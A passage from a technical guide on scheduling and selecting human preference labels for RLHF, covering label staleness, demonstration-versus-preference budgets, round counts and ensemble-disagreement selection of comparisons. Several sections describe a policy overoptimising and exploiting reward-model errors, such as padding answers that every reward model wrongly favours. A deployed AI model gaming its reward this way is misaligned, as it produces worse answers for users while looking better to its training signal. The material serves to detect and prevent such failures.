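The results suggest that staleness was mild. The researchers trained reward models on the newest 1,000 labels, on all labels so far, and on a fixed-size sample drawn equally from all rounds. By the fourth round, three quarters of that sample came from earlier policies. It still did slightly better than the newest labels alone, though not as well as the full pool.

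In these comparisons, however, every round restarted the policy from the original supervised model. First-round labels compared that model's own responses, so they were still on-policy at the start of each later round. Old labels would probably lose value faster if a developer continued from the previous round's policy instead.

The choice of starting point also determined whether early mistakes lasted. Wolf and colleagues compared three options:

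- **Restart.** Each round begins from the original supervised model. This was the most robust choice.
- **Continue.** Each round begins from the previous round's policy. These policies overoptimised in the first round and again in the second, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.
- **Interpolate.** Each round begins from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final parameters. Results improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

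The researchers attribute the failure to recover to responses becoming less varied after prolonged training. New labels can correct the reward model, but if the policy keeps writing much the same response, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward.

The case for early labels is therefore strongest when each round continues from the last policy, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Restarting removes much of the danger, but it requires repeating the training and limits how far the policy can improve. Stopping the first round of optimisation sooner also reduces the danger, and it uses no labels.

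Wolf and colleagues found that gains shrank after the third round, but this is weak evidence for a decreasing schedule. They added 1,000 labels each round, which doubled the pool in the second round and enlarged it by only a third in the fourth. Gains would probably have shrunk for that reason even if the age of the labels made no difference.

The need for new labels also may not fade. Wolf and colleagues relate their setting to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a reward model that remains the best fit to the responses it leads to. One condition is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. Their reinforcement learning algorithm does not generally meet this condition, because a small change in the reward can produce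 a very different policy.

### Demonstrations before preferences

Developers face a similar choice between early and late spending before they collect the first comparison. A developer starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, has to pay first for demonstrations (written answers for the model to imitate) and then for preference labels.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tried budgets of up to 20,000 examples on four tasks: summarising, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. They devoted 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples to demonstrations and used the rest as preference labels for DPO. The study took more than 1,000 training runs.

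Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, results tended to improve as the share of preference labels rose. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Training on preference labels without any demonstrations gave poor results, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, and it did not learn to set out its reasoning in the required format even after training on 10,000 preference labels. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. DPO penalises the policy for moving far from its reference copy, and the required style was far from anything the base model wrote. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preference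 training improved mathematics results by 15–20%.

This is better evidence for compounding than any of the schedule comparisons, but it concerns a policy that cannot yet do the task. The policy in the running example already follows instructions, so it has had its cold-start training. The preference labels also came from fixed datasets, so the study did not test how labels become outdated as a policy changes.

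Those splits assume equal prices for a demonstration and a preference label. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. For human data, they cite estimates of $0.50–1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference label. They simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that favouring demonstrations helped only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a preference label.

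*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) derives a condition for when preference judgements deserve any money at all. It treats a related problem, in which people can either label an example directly or judge between AI-generated outputs. Let $a$ be the share of examples with direct labels and $b$ the share with preference judgements. For large samples, its formula for the expected loss can be rearranged as

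$$\frac{A}{a}+\frac{B}{a+b}+\text{constant}$$

$A$ measures the part of the error that only direct labels reduce, and $B$ the part that either kind reduces. If a direct label costs $\rho$ times as much as a preference judgement, the best plan includes some preference judgements whenever

$$\rho>1+\frac{A}{B}$$

If the two parts are equal, a direct label has to cost more than twice as much, which is close to the price ratio for Raghavendra and colleagues' synthetic data. A developer would have to estimate $A$ and $B$ from a pilot. The condition also does not determine the order in which to collect the two kinds of data.

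### How much the choice matters

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for the whole range of good splits between demonstrations and later training, instead of the single best one. If $P(r)$ is the model's performance when a share $r$ of the budget goes to demonstrations, a split counts as near-optimal when

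$$P(r)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'}P(r')$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss the developer will tolerate. At a tolerance of 10%, the near-optimal splits covered 55–75% of the possible range on most tasks. The result held for DPO and for reinforcement learning on freshly sampled responses. It rests on tests at intervals of 25 percentage points, with budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples, so the edges of the range are approximate.

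The range generally widened with model size, partly because a tolerance of 10% allows a larger absolute loss when the best score is higher.

Wang and colleagues turned the finding into a procedure in which a developer tries five splits on a small model with the full planned budget, keeps those that perform within 5% or 10% of the best, and uses the midpoint of their range for the large model. In tests on models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, the split chosen with a 5% tolerance was also within 5% of the best on the larger model 94.3% of the time. With a 10% tolerance, the figure was 97.1%. A developer could test label schedules on a small model in the same way, with a simulated annotator in place of people. Wang and colleagues studied only two-stage training and left schedules that alternate between stages to future work, so we don't yet know whether the best label schedule also carries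 over to larger models.

By the same 5% tolerance, all three of Yang and colleagues' schedules would count as near-optimal with PairRM as the judge, since the worst is 2.6% below the best. With GPT-4 as the judge, the even schedule is 2.8% below the best and the increasing one is 10.7% below. An even or moderately decreasing schedule is therefore a reasonable starting point for the developer with 18,000 labels. The stronger reasons to give early rounds more labels are that each round continues from the last policy, or that the first reward model would otherwise have very few labels. There is more reason to favour later rounds if the policy changes a lot between rounds, or if each round trains on only its own labels, as DPO often does.

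The two direct comparisons of schedules used simulations, not human annotators. Human annotators may see more near-ties in late rounds, as Meta's did for Llama 2, so a late label may carry less information than an early one. The simulated experiments cannot show whether that is a reason to spend less on late rounds or to buy more labels there to make up for it.

A developer can move unused labels to a later round but cannot recover labels already used, so it may be worth keeping some in reserve even under a decreasing schedule. Lee and colleagues suggested schedules that adapt during training as the next step. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes one for control tasks. The agent asks for help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or stops improving for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again, and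 a fixed budget limits the total number of requests. People respond with the correct action instead of a preference.

That rule relies on a reliable measure of progress, such as the distance to a goal. In RLHF, the obvious substitute is the reward model's score, but this keeps rising during overoptimisation, so the rule would not trigger labelling when new labels were most needed. The agreement rate from the audit is a safer trigger, although it is available only once per round.

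## Working out a schedule and revising it

The experiments support an even or moderately front-loaded schedule, but they do not show how large the first batch should be. A small model can help estimate that size, though its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real project.

### A model of labels going stale

Suppose labels keep only a fraction $g$ of their value each time the policy is retrained. If the developer buys $n_s$ labels in round $s$, the effective number in round $t$ is

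$$N_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t} g^{\,t-s}\,n_s$$

Suppose also that the reward model's error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_t}$, as the error of an average would be, and that the developer wants the smallest total over four rounds. With $g=0.5$ and 4,500 labels per round, the total is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4500}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{6750}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{7875}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{8437.5}}\approx0.0492$$

The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between schedules matters.

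| Schedule | Total, $g=0$ | Total, $g=0.5$ | Total, $g=1$ | Last round only, $g=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 in every round | 0.0596 | 0.0492 | 0.0415 | 0.0109 |
| 9,000 / 3,000 / 3,000 / 3,000 | 0.0653 | 0.0468 | 0.0353 | 0.0125 |
| 3,000 / 3,000 / 3,000 / 9,000 | 0.0653 | 0.0562 | 0.0492 | 0.0093 |
| 18,000 / 0 / 0 / 0 | unbounded | 0.0540 | 0.0298 | 0.0211 |

At $g=0.5$, a large first batch does 5% better than the even split, and a large last batch does 14% worse. If labels never go stale ($g=1$), the developer should buy them all at the start, because each one then helps in every round. If they go stale immediately ($g=0$), each label helps in only one round and the even split is best.

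The ranking reverses if only the last round's error counts. Under the model, that error is lowest, at 0.0075, when all 18,000 labels go to the last round. But the first three rounds would then have no labels to train on, so this is in effect a plan for a single round.

The exact minimum at $g=0.5$ is about 8,450 labels, then 4,225 twice, then only 1,100, for a total of 0.0463. The last batch is small because no later round will benefit from it. That is a bad feature in practice, since the last round usually produces the model that people will use. A simpler rule is to buy just enough labels each round to replace the value that has been lost. With $B$ labels and $K$ rounds, the batches are

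$$n_1=\frac{B}{1+(K-1)(1-g)},\qquad n_2=\dots=n_K=(1-g)\,n_1$$

For the running example, the rule gives 7,200 labels in the first round and 3,600 in each later round. The total error is 0.0471, within 2% of the minimum, and the error is the same in every round. The rule is also correct at both extremes, giving an even split when $g=0$ and a single batch when $g=1$. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) uses similar reasoning to set batch sizes in a different problem. If one batch contributes most of the total error, moving data between batches can reduce that total.

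### When a better policy makes better comparisons

The staleness model treats the rounds' errors as separate, but a poor first policy also produces poor responses for the next round's comparisons. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Their algorithm trains each round only on that round's labels, which corresponds to $g=0$. Under the staleness model, the best schedule would then be an even split, but they derive one in which the batches start large and shrink before a large final batch.

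The explanation depends on coverage, meaning how well the current policy's responses represent those that the ideal policy would write. Let $r$ be the distance between the two policies' parameters, and let $C(r)$ measure the worst coverage at that distance, with 1 for a perfect match and higher values for worse coverage. To shrink the distance by a fixed proportion in one round, the batch has to be roughly proportional to

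$$\frac{C(r)}{r^2}$$

Early on, $C(r)$ is large because the policy rarely writes the responses that matter. Near the end, $r^2$ is tiny, so fine adjustments take many labels. In between, smaller batches are enough. If the first batch is too small, the proof doesn't guarantee that the next policy will be better.

Kim and colleagues also compare working in rounds with collecting every label on the starting policy's responses. Here $C$ measures coverage at the starting distance $R$, and a larger $C$ means poorer coverage. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ from the starting policy alone takes at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Working in rounds takes about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ labels, whichever is larger. Rounds therefore replace the factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ on $C$ with a logarithm, which matters because $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$ in the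 worst case.

These results assume a much simpler policy than a language model, and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A developer cannot calculate $C$ for a real model, so the theory supports the shape of the schedule but cannot be used to set its numbers. It still gives a reason not to let the last batch shrink to 1,100.

### Estimating how fast labels lose value

A developer can estimate $g$ by working out how many new labels would do the job of a set of old ones. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, used this method on Reddit posts, training a small language model on old text and testing it on newer text. For preference labels, the steps would be:

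1. Train a reward model on 2,000 random labels from round one, and measure its agreement with people on round-two pairs that it has not seen.
2. Train others on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels from round two, and test them on the same pairs.
3. Find how many round-two labels give the same agreement as the 2,000 old ones, and divide by 2,000. If the answer is 1,000 labels, $g$ is 0.5.

The estimate will be rough. Suppose doubling the labels raises agreement by two points. A comparison of two reward models on 500 audit pairs is accurate to about three points, which equals the gain from one and a half doublings, so the true $g$ could be anywhere from 0.18 to 1. With 2,000 test pairs, the range narrows to about 0.3–0.84. The developer can get the extra pairs by temporarily holding back some of the new training labels, as long as those were drawn at random.

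The choice of schedule does not need much precision, because the developer mainly needs to know whether old labels keep more than about a third of their value. In the staleness model, the 9,000/3,000/3,000/3,000 schedule and the even split tie when $g$ is about 0.32. Above that, the schedule with the large first batch does better, by 12% at $g=0.8$.

In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the mixed sample of 1,000 labels slightly outperformed the newest 1,000. If $g$ had been 0.5, the mixed sample would have been worth only 469 new labels, so $g$ was probably close to 1 in that experiment. But a developer who does not restart the policy each round should expect a lower value.

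The assumption that $g$ is constant is convenient but doubtful. Valavi and colleagues found that exponential decay fitted their Reddit data best overall, with half-lives from about three years for world news to more than a century for history. But data on some topics lost value suddenly. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value around 2015, as the next US presidential election approached. A policy may likewise change little in one round and a lot in the next, so measuring $g$ again each round is worthwhile.

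The value of $g$ also depends on the size of the batch. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited old data can be worth only a limited amount of new data, because it teaches the model about a distribution that no longer exists. A developer therefore can't compensate for staleness by buying an enormous first batch, as a constant $g$ would imply. The estimate of $g$ should come from a set of old labels close in size to the planned batch.

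### A schedule with a reserve

Since $g$ is uncertain and may change, the developer should commit only part of the budget in advance. One way to divide the 18,000 labels is:

- **First batch:** 7,200 labels, as the replacement rule gives for $g=0.5$.
- **Floor:** 2,400 labels in each of the three later rounds, or 7,200 altogether.
- **Reserve:** 3,600 labels, for any round that turns out to need them.

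The floor guards against unexpected changes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) studies preferences that change over time, and its proof requires some labels at every time step because the learner does not know when the change will come. New labels in every round also let the developer re-estimate $g$.

In the staleness model, saving the whole reserve for round four instead of spending it in round two raises the total error from 0.0467 to 0.0490, or about 5%. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) raises a related objection by proving that when a learner chooses among fixed options, deciding the batch times along the way does essentially no better than the best timetable fixed in advance. A reserve is worth the added error only because policies, prompts and annotators change, unlike the options in that problem.

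Three events should release it.

If the developer releases labels when agreement on the audit sample falls, the threshold can be lower than the 5.7 points needed to rule out chance. A false alarm does little harm, since the developer was going to use those labels anyway. A threshold of 4 points would give a false alarm about 8% of the time when nothing has changed, but it would catch a true fall of 5.7 points 72% of the time, compared with half the time for a 5.7-point threshold.

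A developer can collect new labels when the policy has moved far from where it was at the last collection. Measuring this distance needs no new human judgements, and it can reach the chosen limit before agreement has visibly fallen. No limit suits every case, but a developer can record the distance at which agreement began to fall in round one and use that as the limit for later rounds.

Suppose a product that mostly handled travel questions starts receiving medical ones. The audit won't detect this new domain because its prompt pool is fixed, so the developer has to monitor incoming prompts separately. The released labels should go to the new domain, including a small random sample for checking agreement there.

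Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show why movement of the policy and a change of prompts are worth tracking separately. They prove that the error in a policy's average score, as judged by the reward model, is at most

$$C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{policy}}\times\sqrt{L}$$

where $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. Each $C$ is 1 when nothing has shifted and grows with the mismatch. For prompts, if a kind of prompt made up a share $p_j$ of the labelled data and makes up a share $q_j$ now, the factor is

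$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{q_j^2}{p_j}}$$

If medical questions rise from 5% of prompts to 20%, the factor is 1.2. If they rise from 1% to 20%, it is 2.2, and if the labelled data contained none, the formula gives no limit on the error. The two factors multiply, so a new domain raises this upper limit most when the policy has also moved a long way. The actual error may be much smaller. Tang and colleagues note that their analysis does not give an explicit rule for how many preference labels to buy.

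### When to stop buying

The developer can stop in the middle of a batch, or end the project with labels unspent.

Within a batch, a developer can decide when to stop collecting labels by training reward models on a quarter, a half and all of the labels so far, fitting a curve to their agreement rates, and stopping when the curve predicts that another 1,000 labels would add less than some amount fixed beforehand. This is better than checking every week and stopping at the first flat result, which will usually be too early because a worthwhile improvement may be too small to detect. If doubling the labels adds two percentage points of agreement, going from 7,200 to 8,200 adds about 0.4 points, far less than 500 audit labels can detect.

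Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule that does not depend on seeing an improvement. They describe each comparison by a vector $x$, the difference between the features of its two options, and measure the information collected by the determinant of

$$V=\lambda I+\sum x x^{\top}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ the identity matrix. The determinant grows most when a comparison differs from those already labelled. The algorithm gathers unlabelled pairs until labelling them all would multiply the determinant by a set factor. It then asks for labels on the most informative pairs first, and stops once it has as much information as labelling every pair once would have given. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with synthetic preferences, this version performed best and used far fewer labels than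 the version that labelled everything.

The rule assumes that the features capture what people care about. It also weights old and new labels equally, so a developer whose labels become outdated would have to give the older ones less weight.

Whether to run another round depends on whether the last one improved the policy. The most direct test is to have people choose between responses from the new policy and its predecessor without telling them which is which. With 500 comparisons, the new policy has to win about 54.4% for the improvement to stand out from chance. Detecting a true win rate of 52% would take about 2,400 comparisons. If the new policy does not win, the developer should keep the old one and find out why the new one is no better before buying more labels. The test comparisons can join the training data for the next round, so they need not be an extra expense.

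A project can also stop collecting labels when the reward model's accuracy reaches the limit set by disagreement among people, although further training may still improve the policy. In either case, the developer can save the rest of the label budget for a later model, because labels collected then will describe that model's outputs better than labels collected now.

### How many rounds to have

More rounds keep the labels fresher, but the benefit shrinks quickly. The clearest theory comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, study a clinical trial that assigns patients to one of two treatments and can look at the results only between batches. They measure regret, the benefit lost by not giving everyone the better treatment. With $T$ patients and $M$ batches, the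 worst-case regret grows roughly as

$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

Putting 18,000 into the formula, and ignoring constants and logarithms, gives the following.

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 2 | 690 |
| 3 | 270 |
| 4 | 190 |
| 5 | 160 |
| No limit | 130 |

About $\log_2(\ln T)$ batches, or roughly three when $T$ is 18,000, are enough to match the best possible growth rate of regret. In simulations by Perchet and colleagues with normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, five batches gave lower regret than a standard method that used about fifty.

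The learner needs more rounds if it must also do nearly as well as possible on easy problems, where one option is clearly better. For pairwise comparisons, *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) shows that limiting the learner to $B$ rounds over $T$ comparisons multiplies regret by about $T^{1/B}$. For 18,000 comparisons, that factor is 134 with two rounds, 12 with four and 2.7 with ten. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) proves that about $\ln T$ rounds, or ten here, are enough to nearly match a learner that updates after every comparison, and its tests on real datasets support this.

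These theories are less useful for choosing batch sizes in RLHF. With four batches, Perchet and colleagues' formula puts only about 300 of the 18,000 labels in the first, because in a clinical trial every patient who gets the worse treatment in that batch is harmed. An annotator who reads a bad response is not harmed in the same way, so that reason for a tiny first batch does not apply. A pilot of a few hundred labels is still useful for finding unclear instructions before the developer orders 7,200.

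Waiting time also limits the number of rounds. Perchet and colleagues describe a trial that checks patients six months after treatment. The trial would take a year and a half with their three batches, but 28 years with a method that needed 56 batches. Delays in labelling are shorter but still add up. Suppose a team supplies 2,500 labels a week, about the rate Skywork reported, and each round needs two more weeks for recruiting and briefing annotators, checking their work and training the models. Four rounds would then take 16 weeks and ten would take 28. With ten rounds, each would also get only 200 audit labels, enough to measure 70% agreement to within 6.4 percentage points.

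Kim and colleagues describe a variant of DPO that needs only two rounds. Half its comparisons come from the current policy and half from a fixed collection chosen to cover the possible responses evenly. Choosing that collection means solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for a language model. The four rounds planned in the running example are within a reasonable range of three to five.

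### When the annotators change

A new team of annotators may apply the same instructions differently. Old labels then lose value even though the responses are still relevant, because the new team would have chosen differently.

Son and colleagues simulated such a change by labelling the earlier part of a dataset with one reward model and the later part with another. They then trained Llama 2 7B with a version of DPO that uses the same geometric discount as the staleness model, multiplying each label's loss by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $t$ is the time of the label and $T$ the present. When the change came late and reversed most of the preferences, the discounted version predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. When nothing changed, it was as accurate as ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt instead of discounting hardly helped.

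They used $\gamma=0.95$ in some of these tests, with 100 time steps. If those steps were divided into four rounds, labels would keep about 28% of their weight from one round to the next. This heavy discount worked in those tests, but it may not suit a project in which only the policy changes.

Discounting also assumes that the newest preferences are right. If the new annotators are careless, or come from a group unlike the model's users, the method will make the model worse. The developer needs to find out what changed before discounting older labels. New annotators can relabel 200 pairs from an earlier audit, mixed in with their ordinary work. If two members of the old team agreed on 75% of pairs but old and new annotators agree on only 60%, the instructions or the people have changed. With 200 pairs the margin of error is about 6 points, so the test can detect only large differences. Keeping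 some of the same annotators in every round makes a gradual change easier to notice.

### Signs that a schedule is failing

The audit should report agreement separately for the highest-scoring pairs, because an overall average can hide errors among them. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the reward model's average score moved closer to the true average from round to round, but the full distributions of the two scores diverged again once a policy had moved far from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues point out that errors among high-scoring responses affect training more, because the policy learns to produce those responses. A quarter of a 500-pair sample is 125 pairs, enough to detect only a large fall in agreement.

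| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises while audit agreement falls | The labels no longer cover what the policy writes | Stop optimising sooner and release the reserve |
| People prefer the starting model to the first policy | The first batch was too small for the amount of optimisation | Restart from the original model and buy more labels before training again |
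| Agreement holds overall but falls among high-scoring responses | The policy is exploiting errors that the average hides | Buy labels on those responses |
| Removing the oldest labels improves agreement | Preferences have changed, or labels go stale faster than planned | Discount old labels and move spending later |
| A large new batch adds nothing, although agreement is well below the human limit | The new comparisons are uninformative | Change which comparisons people see before buying more |
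| The reserve is gone by round two | The policy moves too far in each round | Shorten each round of optimisation |

If agreement with human labels has fallen, the developer should check whether annotators also agree less with one another before changing the schedule. Lower agreement among annotators may mean that many pairs are near-ties, and buying labels earlier or later will not help with those. If new annotators disagree with the old ones on the same pairs, the developer should clarify the instructions before spending any of the reserve.

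## Choosing comparisons on which reward models disagree

The schedule sets how many labels each round gets, and the developer must also choose which comparisons people label. A selection rule is a formula that ranks the unlabelled comparisons so that people label the highest-ranked ones.

One family of rules chooses pairs by ensemble disagreement. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels and sends people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. If models that fit the existing labels about equally well predict different preferences for a new pair, those labels are not enough to determine which answer people will prefer, and a new label will be evidence against some of the models.

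### The selection loop

For a later round in the running example, with 2,400 labels to spend, selection could work like this:

1. **Generate candidates.** Draw 24,000 prompts at random and have the current policy write two responses to each.
2. **Score them.** Each reward model predicts which response people would prefer, and a formula turns the predictions for each pair into one number.
3. **Take the top ones.** Pick the 600 pairs with the highest scores.
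4. **Label.** People judge those 600 pairs.
5. **Retrain.** Train the reward models again on all the labels so far, rescore the remaining pairs, and go back to step 3 until the round's 2,400 labels are used up.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes the same cycle in general terms, with a starting model, a pool of unlabelled pairs and a scoring rule as its requirements. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) also retrain the policy after every batch, so each new set of candidates comes from the latest version.

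The developer cannot use disagreement to choose the first pairs to label. Untrained reward models differ only in their random starting parameters, so their disagreement carries no information about people's preferences. The developer can draw the first few hundred pairs at random and select by disagreement after that.

A developer who has the policy write more than two responses per prompt has many more pairs to choose from, because $m$ responses make $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Eight responses make 28 pairs and thirty make 435. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected thirty responses per prompt, each from a different language model, and selected one pair for every prompt, so its rules choose which responses to compare but not which prompts to use. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024)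 started with existing pairs and selected among them, so its rule chose prompts rather than which responses to compare.

### Entropy, variance and information gain

Suppose the ensemble has $K$ reward models, and model $k$ gives the first response a probability $p_k$ of winning. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the $p_k$. Three formulas are commonly used to measure disagreement.

Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the average prediction is:

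$$H(\bar p),\qquad\text{where } H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit when the average is 50–50 and 0 when it is certain.

Variance measures how far the models are from one another:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

Expected information gain is the entropy of the average minus the average of the models' own entropies:

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

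Take two pairs of responses and five reward models.

| | Five predictions | Average | Entropy | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Pair B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.10 | 0.32 bits |

Entropy cannot tell the two pairs apart, because it depends only on the average. The other two scores can. For pair B, the models' own entropies are 0.47, 0.47, 0.72, 0.72 and 1 bit. They average 0.68, which leaves a gain of 0.32. (Dividing by $K-1$ in the variance would give 0.125 for pair B, but would not change the ranking.)

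The 0.32 bits measure how much a person's answer on pair B reduces uncertainty about which of the five models is right. If the models are equally likely to be right, each starts with a weight of 20%. When the person prefers the first response, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to that answer, then rescales the weights to sum to 100%. The weights become 4%, 36%, 8%, 32% and 20%, and uncertainty falls from 2.32 bits to 2.00. It falls by the same amount if the person picks the other response. For pair A, the weights stay at 20% whichever response the person picks.

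The example also separates two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more labels can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the answers themselves, because the responses are about equally good or people differ, and more labels do not remove it. The variance of a yes-or-no label splits exactly into the two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

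The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. For pair A, the equation gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for pair B it gives 0.25 = 0.15 + 0.10. A developer who selects by entropy may therefore use labels on pairs like A, which every model already predicts to be close calls.

If five reward models all give 0.5, that is only weak evidence that people would be divided, because the models may have learned nothing about that kind of text. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, found that the predictions of smaller models bunched around 50%.

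Variance and information gain usually rank pairs similarly, but not always. Consider one pair with predictions of 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and another with 0.99 four times and 0.6 once. The first has the higher variance (0.032 against 0.024), but the second has the higher information gain (0.17 bits against 0.10). The reason is that information gain is roughly

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{2\ln 2\;\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

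so the same spread counts for more when the average prediction is lopsided. An answer that four models consider almost impossible would be very informative if it came.

This makes information gain sensitive to overconfident models. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward models on the assumption that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. The same assumption would limit the effect of overconfidence on information gain. They selected comparisons by variance instead, which they called a crude approximation. They would have preferred to use the expected value of the information, which also takes into account how much a label would improve the policy. A label might settle a disagreement about responses that the policy will never write, which would not improve the policy.

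### Making an ensemble affordable

Five separate reward models take five times as much computing power as one, both to train and to score every candidate. Most recent methods therefore share nearly all of the network among the reward models. Melo and colleagues ran each response through a frozen language model once, saved the resulting list of numbers (its features), and trained several small networks, or heads, to turn the features into scores. Each head has a few million parameters, so five heads of 5 million each would add about 0.4% to a model of 7 billion. Because the language model is frozen, only the heads need retraining between batches, and Melo and colleagues could use base models of up to 140 billion parameters on a single GPU.

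Heads that start from similar parameters and see the same labels can end up nearly identical, and then there is little disagreement to measure. Developers have several ways to keep them apart:

- **Resampled labels.** Christiano and colleagues trained each reward model on a random draw from the labels, with replacement. Each draw from 7,200 labels contains about 4,550 different ones, and some of those more than once.
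- **Randomised prior functions.** Each head gets a companion network $g_k$ with random parameters that never change. The score is $f_k+\alpha g_k$, and training adjusts only $f_k$. Near labelled examples, $f_k$ learns to cancel the random part, so the heads agree. Further away it has no reason to, and the heads differ.
- **Anchoring.** A penalty in the loss keeps each head's parameters close to their own random starting values. *RewardUQ* uses this penalty, and so do Melikidze and colleagues, who let it fade as labels accumulate.

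Measuring disagreement from raw scores can overstate it. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two heads can make the same predictions even though one scores every response 10 points higher. Computing the spread from the predicted probabilities, as above, avoids this problem. Methods that need a range for each response's score have to remove such offsets during training, and both *RewardUQ* and Melikidze and colleagues do so with a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

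Besides small heads, three other methods can limit the compute needed to estimate uncertainty. A developer can train several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters spread through all the layers of the model. They can change the features as well as the score, but each adapter needs its own pass through the network. Dropout uses one model, which scores each response several times with different features switched off at random. A Bayesian linear head calculates the uncertainty of a single linear layer without sampling. *RewardUQ* compared these three methods with an ensemble of heads, but tested the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they need. The linear head performed best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads when the training data was UltraFeedback, a large public set of AI-labelled comparisons.

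Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, do without separate members altogether. They train one reward model on a small warm-up set and record how its parameters move. From the main directions of movement they build a fixed matrix $A$, and they then consider only reward models whose parameters have the form

$$\theta=Az+\theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the end point of the warm-up and $z$ contains just 200 numbers. An extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, maintains a Gaussian distribution over $z$ and updates it after each label. To score a pair, the developer draws perhaps 100 values of $z$, each of which defines a complete reward model. The saving comes from the size of the distribution. The covariance matrix for 200 numbers has 40,000 entries, while that for a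 network with a million parameters would have a trillion.

In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, this method trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five, largely because each update uses only the newest label. But they trained small reward models for control tasks on 60 comparisons, and they say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models the size of a language model. A single Gaussian is also suited to only one annotator with stable preferences. When they used labels from many people, none of the methods they tested predicted the answers well.

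### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement exposes only the errors that the models do not share. In the earlier example of the policy that learned to write ever longer answers, all five reward models learn from the labels that longer is better. Given a padded answer of 900 words and a good one of 300, each gives the padded answer a 0.9 probability of winning. Variance and information gain are zero, and entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the pair ranks low under all three formulas. People may never see it, and the policy can go on exploiting the error.

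Resampling the labels doesn't help, because every sample contains the same pattern. Random starting points don't help much either if the data pushes every head towards the same answer. The models also share the weaknesses of their common backbone. If its frozen features barely distinguish a correct proof from one with a subtle mistake, no head can tell them apart, and the models may all give 0.5, as for pair A.

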